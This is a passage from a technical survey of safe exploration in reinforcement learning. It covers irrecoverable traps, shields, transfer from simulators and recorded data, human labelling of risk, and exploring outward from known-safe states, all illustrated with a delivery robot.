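Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is strictly irreparable, because the agent could make up for it in a long enough run. A trap is different because it is a state or group of states that the agent can never leave. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved what happens to an agent with a very ambitious goal in a world with traps.

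The goal is asymptotic optimality. In every environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward must approach the best any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. This is weaker than requiring low regret, which compares the agent with the best it could have done from the beginning.

The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward does not approach the maximum. Under this assumption, every conceivable event either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Since the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent either destroys itself or loses any real ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome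 incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom of action before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has driven down a staircase nine times and then never does so again, although it often passes the top. Another possible environment matches everything the robot has experienced but gives the maximum reward forever after a tenth descent. The robot would behave the same way there and miss this reward every time it passed the stairs, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. To be asymptotically optimal in every environment, it has to make the tenth descent and, by the same argument, every later one.

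If each descent destroys the robot with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $N$ descents is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, this bound is about 5% after 3,000 descents, and it tends to zero as $N$ grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that only have to approach optimality on average over time. Their result applies to dangers the agent could encounter in a fixed share of its steps.

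A destroyed agent satisfies the definition of asymptotic optimality, because no policy could do better from its current state. Asymptotic optimality therefore gives an agent no reason to avoid traps.

The theorem is less alarming for agents with weaker aims. It gives no deadline for the fatal descent, so a robot with a ten-year service life might never attempt it. It also applies only to agents that must be optimal in *every* computable environment. A designer who rules out endless reward at the bottom of the stairs removes the robot's reason to drive down them, but ruling it out again requires outside knowledge. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would lead to flight, but never tested the idea and so never found out.

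An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs may also stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives either 0 forever or 1 from some unknown time onwards, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. After a failed trial at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of 1/103 to the second action ever giving a reward. Another trial would then be worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 it gets by staying with the first action, so it never tries again.

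Such an agent's safety depends on its initial beliefs, because it will try a dangerous action if it starts out too confident that the action is harmless. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the opposite failure, in which "dogmatic" initial beliefs can keep an agent from exploring at all while its current policy yields more than some small amount of reward. Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a supervisor in the long run and leaving exploration to that supervisor. An agent with a risk limit also has a modest goal. It can explore freely among actions it has good reason to think safe, for example to learn which of two dry corridors is faster.

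### How standard theory hides the problem

Much of reinforcement learning theory guarantees low regret without any of these assumptions by assuming instead that the agent can recover from every mistake. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) measures how hard recovery is by the diameter $D$, the smallest number such that, for every pair of states, some policy gets the agent from one to the other in at most $D$ steps on average. If a technician needs 500 steps to get a fallen robot running again, the diameter is at least 500. If nobody can repair the robot, the diameter is infinite and a regret bound that depends on $D$ gives no guarantee.

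The diameter $D$ also limits what any algorithm can achieve. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites a lower bound on worst-case regret that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$.

Resets work in a similar way. If somebody returns the agent to its starting point every 100 steps, it loses 100 steps of reward by choosing Hell instead of Heaven, then chooses correctly after the reset. The delivery robot's tests relied on this, since each trip began at the same door even if the robot had fallen on the last one.

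Plaut and colleagues point out that some guarantees hide the problem less obviously, by comparing the agent with the best policy only in states the agent has reached. All actions are equally bad in Hell, so an agent there incurs no regret by this measure. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a supervisor that starts from the same state and follows a separate path. If the supervisor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret over $T$ steps is $T-1$.

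Despite its title, *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) excludes traps, because it assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from anywhere it can go. It drops the requirement that the agent can reach every state from every other, but only to allow for states the agent can never enter, such as a wall in the video game Breakout with a hole in the middle and no gap leading to it. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) achieves the best possible long-run regret when the agent can reach every state from every other, and leaves the general case open. A designer who relies on a regret guarantee should therefore ask what happens after the worst possible mistake and who would bear the burden of recovery.

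### Six assumptions and how to check them

When recovery is impossible or too expensive, the designer needs another assumption, and often more than one, to distinguish safe actions from catastrophic ones. Liaw and Plaut needed both smoothness and a harmless way to abstain. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that even with a supervisor, an agent in general either keeps asking for help forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can safely ask less and less often only if the supervisor's policy is simple enough to learn.

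Other methods combine assumptions in a similar way. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes an initial set of safe states and a known value of $L$, and proves that the agent stays safe throughout with a chosen probability. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent switches to a policy already known to be safe before its uncertainty grows too large. Liaw and Plaut note that methods with a safe fallback usually assume a maximum harm per step and a known amount of slack, which is the gap between the fallback's cost and the permitted limit. Their performance bounds get worse as the slack shrinks.

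The agent's own trials can refute these assumptions but can't prove them, so the evidence must come from other sources, such as physics, accident records or tests where failure does no damage. The earlier arithmetic applies to some of these checks. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a baseline policy uses at most half of a risk limit of 0.01, the designer needs 598 trips without a failure, twice as many as for the full limit.

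A sensible starting point is an assumption the designer can already support. The delivery robot has a safe long route and a technician nearby, so it is natural to assume a baseline policy and a supervisor. Smoothness is harder to defend, because a fraction of a millimetre of water may make a safe floor slippery.

| Assumption | What it permits | What it costs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
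| Known dangers: a complete list of harmful actions or states | Blocking them from the first trip | Work to write the list; no protection from anything missing | Compare the list with accident and near-miss records from similar machines |
| Partial model: which transitions are possible, or limits on their probabilities | Calculating risks for actions the agent has never tried | Modelling work; too much caution where the limits are wide | Look for events that the model excludes; a single one refutes it |
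| Outside data: records from other agents, people or simulators | A first risk estimate without failures by this agent | Somebody else's failures; little help with actions the records lack | Count the trials and failures for each action, and compare the conditions with those in use |
| Smoothness: similar situations carry similar risks | Judging an untried action by its neighbours | A known $L$; trials that multiply with each added dimension | Search for sudden thresholds; the steepest change in the data shows only that $L$ is at least that large |
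| Baseline policy with slack | Experiments whose possible harm fits within the slack | Slow learning when the slack is small | Run the baseline policy until a confidence bound on its risk is well below the limit |
| Supervisor who can advise or step in | Learning about dangers without trying them | The supervisor's time; harm whenever the agent fails to ask | Stage hazards, and record how often the agent asks and the supervisor responds correctly in time |

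## Getting risk estimates before the agent acts

A designer can estimate some risks before the agent acts in the real environment by calculating them from a partial model, letting the agent fail in a simulator, using records of what others did, or asking people to judge examples of behaviour. Any of these estimates can be wrong, so the designer needs a way to find the errors that does less harm than waiting for the agent to fail.

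### Calculating risk from a partial model

To build a shield, the designer needs to know where each action can lead, how likely each result is and which states are errors, but not what earns reward. This is enough to calculate the lowest risk the agent can still achieve after each action:

$$\rho_{\min}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\rho_{\min}(s'),\qquad \rho_{\min}(s)=\min_a \rho_{\min}(s,a)$$

As before, error states have risk 1 and safe endings have risk 0. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action, so the designer doesn't have to repeat the calculation whenever the agent's policy changes.

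Suppose the delivery robot's short route crosses a ramp, where it skids with probability 0.1. During a skid, it falls with probability 0.05 if it brakes and 0.3 if it accelerates. The robot can also take a staircase, where it falls with probability 0.02. A shield with a limit of 0.01 treats these actions as follows.

| State | Action | Lowest achievable risk | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
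| At the door | Long route | 0 | Allow |
| At the door | Ramp | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | Allow |
| At the door | Stairs | 0.02 | Block |
| Skidding | Brake | 0.05 | Allow, as the safest action left |
| Skidding | Accelerate | 0.3 | Block |

Neither action in a skid meets the limit, so the shield needs a fallback. Brorholt and colleagues use one that allows only actions whose risk is within a small margin of the safest action's. The ramp's risk of 0.005 depends on this fallback. Without it, the robot might learn to accelerate out of skids because that saves time, and the ramp's risk would be 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

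Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare every action with the safest one available, because in some states all actions are dangerous. Their shield allows an action if

$$\delta\,\rho_{\min}(s,a)\le \rho_{\min}(s)$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\delta$ at 0.1, an action may carry up to ten times the risk of the safest one. This works badly for the delivery robot. At the door the safest action has no risk at all, so the shield blocks the ramp, although the ramp's risk is only half the designer's limit. In a skid the safest action has a risk of 0.05, so the shield allows the robot to accelerate.

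Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They first counted how often the ghosts made each move in small mazes, depending on roughly where the player was. They then used these counts to estimate the probabilities of the ghosts' moves in larger mazes. The shield's model included the positions of the player and ghosts but not the remaining dots, which reduced one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$. That was still too many to analyse at once, so the researchers looked only ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately. The table gives the share of its 300 training games that the agent won.

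| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Every game ended in a win or a capture. In the smallest maze, the shield reduced captures from 96% of games to 16%. In the largest maze, the agent scored more points with the shield, but a ghost still caught it every time. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded. In a second test, a forklift shared a warehouse with other vehicles. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%, and shielding more crossings added little.

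A shield that looks too few steps ahead can fail to make an agent any safer. In an experiment by Brorholt and colleagues, an agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then followed its choice for 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the final policy ended in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as with no shield. When it looked at least 100 steps ahead, this never happened. A designer can test for this problem by lengthening the lookahead until the calculated risks stop changing. However, the extra safety may reduce the reward. In another task, where the agent flew near a gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

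### Leaving out what doesn't affect safety

A smaller model is easier to check and compute. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) merges states that differ only in ways that don't affect cost. For example, a taxi's fuel consumption depends on where it drives, not on its passengers, so a model used to keep it from running out of fuel can ignore the passengers. Merging states must not change a policy's expected cost.

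An agent that plans with the merged states can satisfy the cost constraint from its first episode, but it may collect less reward because it ignores details that affect reward. Planning with all the details can eventually produce the best policy, but there is no safety guarantee while the agent learns. The algorithm therefore starts with the cautious policy and moves towards the more rewarding one. Its guarantee covers average cost, so a designer who wants a limit on each route still has to add one.

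### Why safe steps can add up to a dangerous trip

A shield that checks each action separately may not limit the total risk. Suppose the delivery robot passes ten shortcuts on one trip, each with a 0.01 probability of a fall. The shield allows every one, because the robot could always continue safely afterwards. If the robot takes all ten, it falls with probability $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%.

Keeping a running total of the risk does not fully solve this problem. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and allow every policy that respects it. In a version of their example, an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms. Each room offers one harmless action and one certain to end in disaster, and the risk limit is 0.5. A policy that chooses disaster in only one room has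 a total risk of 0.5, so it respects the limit. But the shield must act on information about only the room the agent has entered. If it allows the disastrous action in both rooms, it also allows a policy with a risk of 1. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that respects the limit.

The designer therefore has to decide what the shield should assume about paths the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour everywhere else. It blocked few actions in their tests, but its safety guarantee is weak. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour everywhere else and keeps the total risk within the limit, but in the tests it allowed only the safest actions. They also built shields that start out strict and add permissions one by one, based on records of what agents tried, as long as the total risk stays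 within the limit. These shields still guaranteed the limit and allowed considerably more actions than the pessimistic one, though a permissive shield of this kind may need a very large set of recorded situations.

### Shields with uncertain or missing information

The designer often knows what can happen but not how likely it is. Brorholt and colleagues therefore give each transition a range of probabilities, which narrows as the agent collects data. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

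The robust shield was not always safer in the experiments. In an aircraft task, the agent with a robust shield learned a policy that was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, compared with 7.3% for an agent without a shield. The shield had kept the agent on a mediocre route, which looked relatively safe only because the agent had more data about it.

To keep such a shield from stopping exploration, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore it on a random 5% of steps. This led to better routes in two of their five environments, but it also removes the protection when the agent is trying something unfamiliar. Over 1,000 trips, the delivery robot would make about 50 unprotected choices at the door, some of which would take it down the stairs.

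More data can narrow a range, but these models still assign zero probability to any transition the designer left off the original list, including dangerous ones. Suppose a loose mat on the ramp makes the robot fall on 2% of its trips, and the model omits this. The calculated risk is still 0.005, while the true risk is about 0.025.

To catch such errors, the designer can have the robot report every event that the model treats as impossible. A stumble on the mat would then count as a warning even if the robot recovered. The designer can also check the model's predictions about harmless events. The model predicts about 10 skids in 100 supervised crossings of the ramp. If the robot skids 30 times, the skid probability is clearly wrong, and the designer learns this after one or two falls on average. Measuring the fall probability directly would take many more falls.

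### Learning about risk where failures are cheap

A designer without a model can let the agent fail where failure is harmless, then use what the agent learned on the real task. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic on a practice task to estimate the risk of each action. On the real task, the critic blocks actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold, much as in the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues.

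An action's risk depends on what the agent does next. If the practice data came mostly from poor early policies, even a careful action would look dangerous, because a reckless one often followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes in which it was already filtering the agent's actions. During practice the agent also favours actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, so much of its data comes from cases where an error in the critic would change the decision.

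They tested this on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal either by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route. The agent fell into the lava in about 1% of episodes while it learned the new task. In the second, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while an agent with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often. The third task was to turn a cube in a robotic hand. The agent with the critic dropped the cube least often, but the one without a critic performed the task better.

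These failure rates cover only the new task. Failures during practice waste only computing time if the designer has a good simulator, but they belong in the total if the agent practices on a real machine at low speed.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered agent keeps its risk within the threshold throughout the new task, but only under demanding assumptions. The critic must be accurate, the practice data must cover every state and action that comes up later, and a safe action must always be available. They also assume that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, so the proof does not cover the rare failures that a designer with a low risk limit cares about most. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, it does not apply to a task in which some action leads directly to a fall with probability 0.005.

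### Transferring a cautious guide

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, transfer a whole policy, called the guide. The guide learns in a controlled environment where it may break the safety rules. It gets no reward for a particular task, only a bonus for moving around, so it learns to explore widely while keeping its expected cost within a limit. A second agent, the student, then learns the real task with the guide's help.

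The student receives extra reward for acting as the guide would. The size of this reward depends on the same multiplier that penalises cost, so the guide has more influence while the student is unsafe and less as the student becomes safer. In the version that worked best, the student starts each episode, and after the first unsafe contact the guide takes over for the rest of the episode.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks built with Safety Gym. It was the only method they tried that kept the average cost within the limit throughout the student's training. A version that simply reduced the guide's share of actions over time went over the limit in the harder tasks. Giving two standard algorithms a policy from earlier practice didn't make them safer, and Yang and colleagues suspect that such a policy adapts poorly to a new reward. A later version, *Reinforcement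 Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), again reports that the student solved its task without violating the constraints, and faster than agents that learned from scratch or adapted an earlier policy.

The evaluation leaves out the guide's own training, which is reasonable if the controlled environment really is harmless. The larger weakness is that the guide takes over only after something has gone wrong. That may be early enough if the first contact is a brush against a vase, but not if it is a crash. The method also assumes that the controlled environment contains everything relevant to safety, so that any policy safe there is also safe in the real task.

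### Checking a simulator against the real machine

That assumption fails when the simulator differs from the real world in a way that affects harm. If the simulated ramp has more grip than the real one, a critic trained in the simulator will underestimate the risk of every fast turn. Srinivasan and colleagues tested one physical change, raising the friction of the four-legged robot's feet between practice and the new task, and report that their method still worked. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the method would work on a slippery floor.

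A direct check would group real actions by their predicted risk and compare each group's predictions with its actual failure rate. For risks near 0.01, this would take hundreds of trials per group, by the earlier arithmetic. It usually takes fewer trials to compare physical quantities that the robot can measure on every trip. If the simulated robot stops within 20 centimetres on a wet floor and the real one needs 35, a few braking tests at low speed will show the difference before anything falls over. The designer can then correct the simulator and retrain the critic. Even if the stopping distances match, the simulator may have other errors, such as leaving out loose mats.

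### Using recorded data and demonstrations

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from existing records. Wachi and colleagues point out that this makes training inherently safe, since the agent takes no actions. However, someone had to act to produce the records, and the agent will act after training.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a shield from records before the new policy ever runs. The designer must tell the algorithm which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The algorithm then estimates each transition's probability from the data and adds a margin on both sides:

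$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the records contain the action in that state, and $\delta_T$ is the permitted probability that the true value lies outside the range. The shield uses the worst probabilities within these ranges, so with high confidence every action it allows meets the limit if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Like the shields above, it does not count the risk the agent has already taken.

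This margin, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, is very wide for rare events. To show with $\delta_T=0.05$ that the short route's risk is below 0.01, the designer would need about 18,400 recorded trips without a fall, compared with only 299 under the exact calculation used earlier. Galesloot and colleagues chose the inequality for its simplicity but acknowledge that other methods can give tighter ranges. A designer with a low risk limit should use one of them. For 1,000 unknown probabilities and an overall confidence of 95%, the exact method needs about 990 failure-free records of each, compared with about 53,000 under Hoeffding's inequality.

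On four simulated tasks, policies learned with the shield did better than those learned without it, especially when there was little data. In a Pac-Man-like maze, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, small datasets produced shielded policies that stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal, which is sensible when the data can't show that any path to the goal is safe. But the data came from policies that chose actions at random at least half the time. Few owners of a real plant would allow that, and data from careful operators cover far fewer actions.

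### How many demonstrations are enough?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studied how the amount of recorded data limits what an agent can later learn safely. The agent learns first from demonstrations and then by acting. It learns how to reach the goal from successful demonstrations and where the danger begins from deliberate violations, so the demonstrations have to include both. It also uses them to learn a safe set, the states it considers safe to enter, and explores only within that set.

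In three simulated navigation tasks, the results depended sharply on the number of demonstrations. An agent that had to steer around a block earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations, and one that had to pass through a narrow pipe needed at least 50. In the third task, where the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its speed, no number the researchers tried produced a reliable policy.

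The agents had become too cautious. With too few demonstrations, an agent often failed to reach the goal, and each failure made its safe set smaller. After 50 rounds of further learning, one agent's safe set was almost empty, so it treated every move as unsafe and stayed where it started. The robot with a pessimistic guess about the short route had the same problem, but this agent became pessimistic through learning.

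Quessy and colleagues propose a remedy they call optimistic forgetting. When the agent's recent return is too low, the agent deletes its last 25 episodes from memory, which keeps the safe set from closing off the way to the goal. With this change, 25 demonstrations were enough for the first task, and the agent in the third task learned to reach its goal from 125 demonstrations. The method needs some demonstrations of success to start from. Because deletion is based on return, it may also discard episodes that contain useful evidence of danger. A designer who adopts the method should store violations separately, as Lipton and colleagues do with their danger buffer.

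Collecting more data automatically doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Quessy and colleagues also had agents generate their own demonstrations without a hand-designed controller. They easily produced large amounts of data, but found it hard to get a useful balance between violations and attempts to reach the goal. On a real machine, the agent would actually have to fail to demonstrate each violation.

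### When the records contain no failures

Records without failures can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose a building's manager has always closed the short route on wet days, so the designer's records of 3,000 trips without a fall all come from dry days. Dividing 3 by the number of trips gives an upper bound of 0.001 on the risk per trip, well below the designer's limit. This bound is correct for dry days. But if one day in five is wet and a robot falls on 15% of wet trips, a robot that uses the route every day has a risk of 0.03, which is 30 times the bound.

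Adding more dry-day records would make the bound even more misleading. The designer can catch this by counting the records separately for each combination of action and condition, and treating a combination with no records as unknown instead of safe. Here the designer would find no trips on wet days. If the records don't mention the weather, the designer can ask why each trip went ahead and why others didn't, since the people who ran the route may have been avoiding the danger.

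The designer can also test the trained estimate by holding back some records that contain failures and checking whether it gives them a higher risk than similar successful trips. If there are no failures to hold back, the designer has no evidence that the estimate can distinguish failures from successes, and may have to stage some failures with padding to limit the damage.

### Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

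People can sometimes recognise danger in a situation that nobody has been in. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) uses this ability before the agent acts. The method first trains a model of the environment on existing data, then uses the model to generate short imagined sequences of behaviour. A person labels the steps as good, neutral or unsafe. The agent learns a reward function from the labels and uses it to plan.

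The method chooses the sequences whose labels will be most informative. Some show behaviour that the current reward model rates very high, which can reveal that the agent would seek out something harmful. Others show behaviour that the model rates very low, that several copies of the model rate differently, or that differs from anything labelled so far. The person labels the sequences before the agent acts, without having to watch it and step in. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), a DeepMind paper, later applied the method to a three-dimensional game with data from human contractors. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

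A label can show that a situation is harmful, but usually not how often it would occur. A person can easily spot the delivery robot falling in a video, but the share of imagined trips that end in falls depends on the model that generated them. If that model learned only from dry floors, it may show the robot crossing a puddle without slipping, and the person will correctly label the video as safe. The designer can check for this kind of error in the model by generating sequences that begin like real recorded trips and comparing how the two continue. The test is better if it includes hazards missing from the original data, such as a staged skid on a padded floor.

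### Labelling a language model's answers

The same approach is simpler for a language model that only writes text, because its answers are the behaviour to be judged. Wachi and colleagues cite Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023) as a representative way of balancing helpfulness against harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In Safe RLHF, people compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they don't have to combine the two in a single judgement. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons, along with labels marking each answer as harmful or harmless, train a cost model that gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

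A Lagrangian method then trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost below a bound. The cost model estimates harm, and the designer decides separately how cautiously to change the language model during this fine-tuning. Because the bound applies to an average, it has the weakness described earlier for expected cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average 0, although one answer in ten is very harmful. A designer who cares about the probability of a harmful answer has to count such answers separately.

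### Measuring the labellers' mistakes

Even a small rate of labelling errors matters when harm is rare. Suppose people watch realistic videos of the robot's trips, miss 20% of the falls and report a fall on 1% of the safe trips. If the true risk is 0.005, they will report falls at a rate of

$$0.8\times0.005+0.01\times0.995\approx0.014$$

This is above the limit of 0.01, so the designer would reject an acceptable route. Most of the reported falls never happened.

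The designer can measure both error rates by mixing in videos whose outcome is already known. If labellers detect a share $h$ of real falls and wrongly report a share $f$ of safe trips, a reported rate $q$ implies a true rate of

$$p=\frac{q-f}{h-f}$$

With the figures above, this gives 0.005 again. The correction is unreliable when false reports greatly outnumber real falls, because a small mistake in $f$ then changes the answer a lot. If $f$ were really 0.008 instead of 0.01, the risk estimated from the same reports would be about 0.0075. The correction also can't fix an error that all the labellers share, such as failing to recognise a subtly wrong dose in a medical answer. To find such errors, the designer needs relevant experts, or evidence about what happened when someone followed the advice.

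### When a test can do damage

Labelling works well for written answers partly because a dangerous answer does little damage if only a labeller reads it, although reading it can distress the labeller. The designer can therefore collect many harmful answers and learn from them. But an agent that sends emails, changes files or submits forms may do damage before anyone labels the action. For example, if an agent submits a real order form during a test, a company may ship the goods before a labeller sees the mistake.

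A designer can avoid this kind of harm by testing the agent on copies of websites that send nothing to the outside world. People can then label whole sequences of actions, including the damage those actions would have done, as safely as they label text. But a copy is a simulator, and it may lack the login pages, error messages or access restrictions that would change the agent's behavior on the real site. Before relying on the results, the designer should compare the copy with logs of ordinary sessions on the real site and add any missing obstacles.

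## Exploring outward from states known to be safe

A model, a simulator or a set of records covers only some of the situations an agent may meet, so the agent has to learn about the rest by acting in the real environment. It can do this with less risk if its designer can give it a small safe region to start from and has reason to think that similar situations are similarly dangerous. The agent then explores outward in short steps, using what it observes at each step to judge whether the next is safe.

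### Judging a place by its neighbours

Suppose the delivery robot must find out how far it can go along a corridor with an uneven floor. It topples if it tilts by more than 10 degrees. Its designer knows that the first metre is safe and that the tilt changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. Liaw and Plaut assumed this kind of smoothness for rewards. Here the Lipschitz constant $L$ is 2.

At 1 metre the robot measures a tilt of 4 degrees. Its sensor is accurate to within 1 degree, so the true tilt there is at most 5. Write $q(x)$ for the true tilt at position $x$, and $u(x')$ for the upper bound at a position $x'$ that the robot has measured. Smoothness then gives

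$$q(x)\ \le\ q(x')+L\,|x-x'|\ \le\ u(x')+L\,|x-x'|$$

The robot may go anywhere that keeps the right-hand side at or below 10. From 1 metre, that means $5+2(x-1)\le10$, or $x\le3.5$. The robot has never been at 3.5 metres, but it can rule out a fall there and at every point on the way. It drives there, measures again and recalculates.

| Position | Measured tilt | Upper bound | Furthest safe position |
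|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4° | 5° | 3.5 m |
| 3.5 m | 6° | 7° | 5 m |
| 5 m | 8° | 9° | 5.5 m |
| 5.5 m | 9° | 10° | 5.5 m |

The steps get shorter as the tilt approaches the limit, and the robot stops at 5.5 metres. In a building with many corridors, it would repeat the same loop: measure, work out which new places pass, discard any it could not return from, and drive to one of the rest.

The safety proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* uses this inequality at every step. If every place approved so far is safe and the bounds are correct, the next place approved must also be safe. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the measurement bounds, the constant $L$ and the starting region.

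The robot can learn about toppling without toppling because its tilt rises gradually before it falls. If it could record only falls, it would again need about 300 safe crossings to show that the risk at a single place was below 0.01. A designer using this approach should first look for a quantity, such as tilt, temperature or distance to an obstacle, that changes before harm occurs.

### Combining measurements with a Gaussian process

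Many methods replace the fixed rule with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses all the measurements so far to give every position an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The standard deviation is small near measured positions and grows with distance from them. The agent treats a position as safe if

$$\mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\le q_{\max}$$

where $q_{\max}$ is the limit and $\beta$ sets the caution. With $\beta$ at 2, an estimated tilt of 7 degrees passes if its standard deviation is 1 and fails if it is 2.

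Sui and colleagues introduced this approach in 2015 with the SafeOpt algorithm. It suits tasks such as tuning a controller, where the agent can try any setting judged safe, whatever it tried before. A robot, however, can only reach a place by travelling there. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turchetta and colleagues adapted the approach to moving agents. Their 2016 algorithm, SafeMDP, accounts for how the agent can move between states. GoOSE, from 2019, leaves the choice of destination to a separate exploration algorithm and learns about the safety only of places that help the agent get there.

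These algorithms keep two sets of places. The pessimistic set contains places that are safe even at their upper bounds, and the agent enters only these. The optimistic set also contains places that would be safe at their lower bounds, which are worth investigating. The agent looks for places in the pessimistic set that border places outside it, and usually measures where its uncertainty is greatest, because it would learn little from measuring the first metre of the corridor again.

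### Being able to come back

A place can be harmless but impossible to leave. The robot may roll down a 9-degree slope without toppling, but its wheels may slip on the way back up. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this with skiing into a valley that has no lift. They add that most exploration algorithms assume recovery from every mistake is possible, which is rarely true of physical machines.

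Their remedy is a limit on the probability of getting stranded. Imagine that somebody recalls the agent at a random time $T$. Until then it follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$, and afterwards a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is acceptable if some return policy satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0 \text{ after the recall}\big)\ \ge\ \delta$$

where $s_0$ is the agent's home state and $\delta$ is a level that the designer chooses. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. If the robot is 95% confident that its wheels will grip on the way up, and $\delta$ is 0.99, a plan that always takes it down the slope fails the test.

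Moldovan and Abbeel show why some simpler definitions of safety would not work. A list of safe states and actions is not enough, because an action may be acceptable once but dangerous when repeated. If an action has a 0.1 probability of stranding the robot, the robot's probability of being able to return is 0.9 after one use but only about 0.35 after ten. Knowing that a way back exists is not enough either, because the robot may have to choose between two staircases without knowing which one leads home and which one traps it.

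Planning with average probabilities can mislead as well. Suppose a door behind the robot either always opens or never does, and the robot considers these equally likely. An average model treats the door as opening on half of all attempts, so it predicts that the robot will get out if it keeps trying, although the true probability of getting out is one half.

Deciding whether any policy meets the return condition is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute, in which the agent plans with average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for uncertain transitions. Every policy that meets this condition also meets the original one, though the agent may reject some safe policies. The method worked on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares, and the tests included a map of Martian terrain. But the agent calculates the return probability from its own beliefs,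 so a robot that is wrongly confident about its grip can judge a policy safe and then get stuck.

### Moving through a world that pushes back

SafeOpt and its successors take little account of random movement. In the example above, a robot that can skid half a metre past its target should aim for 3 metres instead of 3.5. Shinde and colleagues require that a new place be safe, that every place where the agent might land while heading for it be safe, and that the agent be able to get back to the approved region despite further skids.

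To check that the agent can return home, their algorithm starts with all the places that seem safe. It keeps a place only if the agent has an action there with some chance of progress towards home and no chance of leaving the set. Removing one place may block the route home from another, so the algorithm repeats the check until it has no more places to remove. The agent can then eventually get home with probability 1 from every place that remains.

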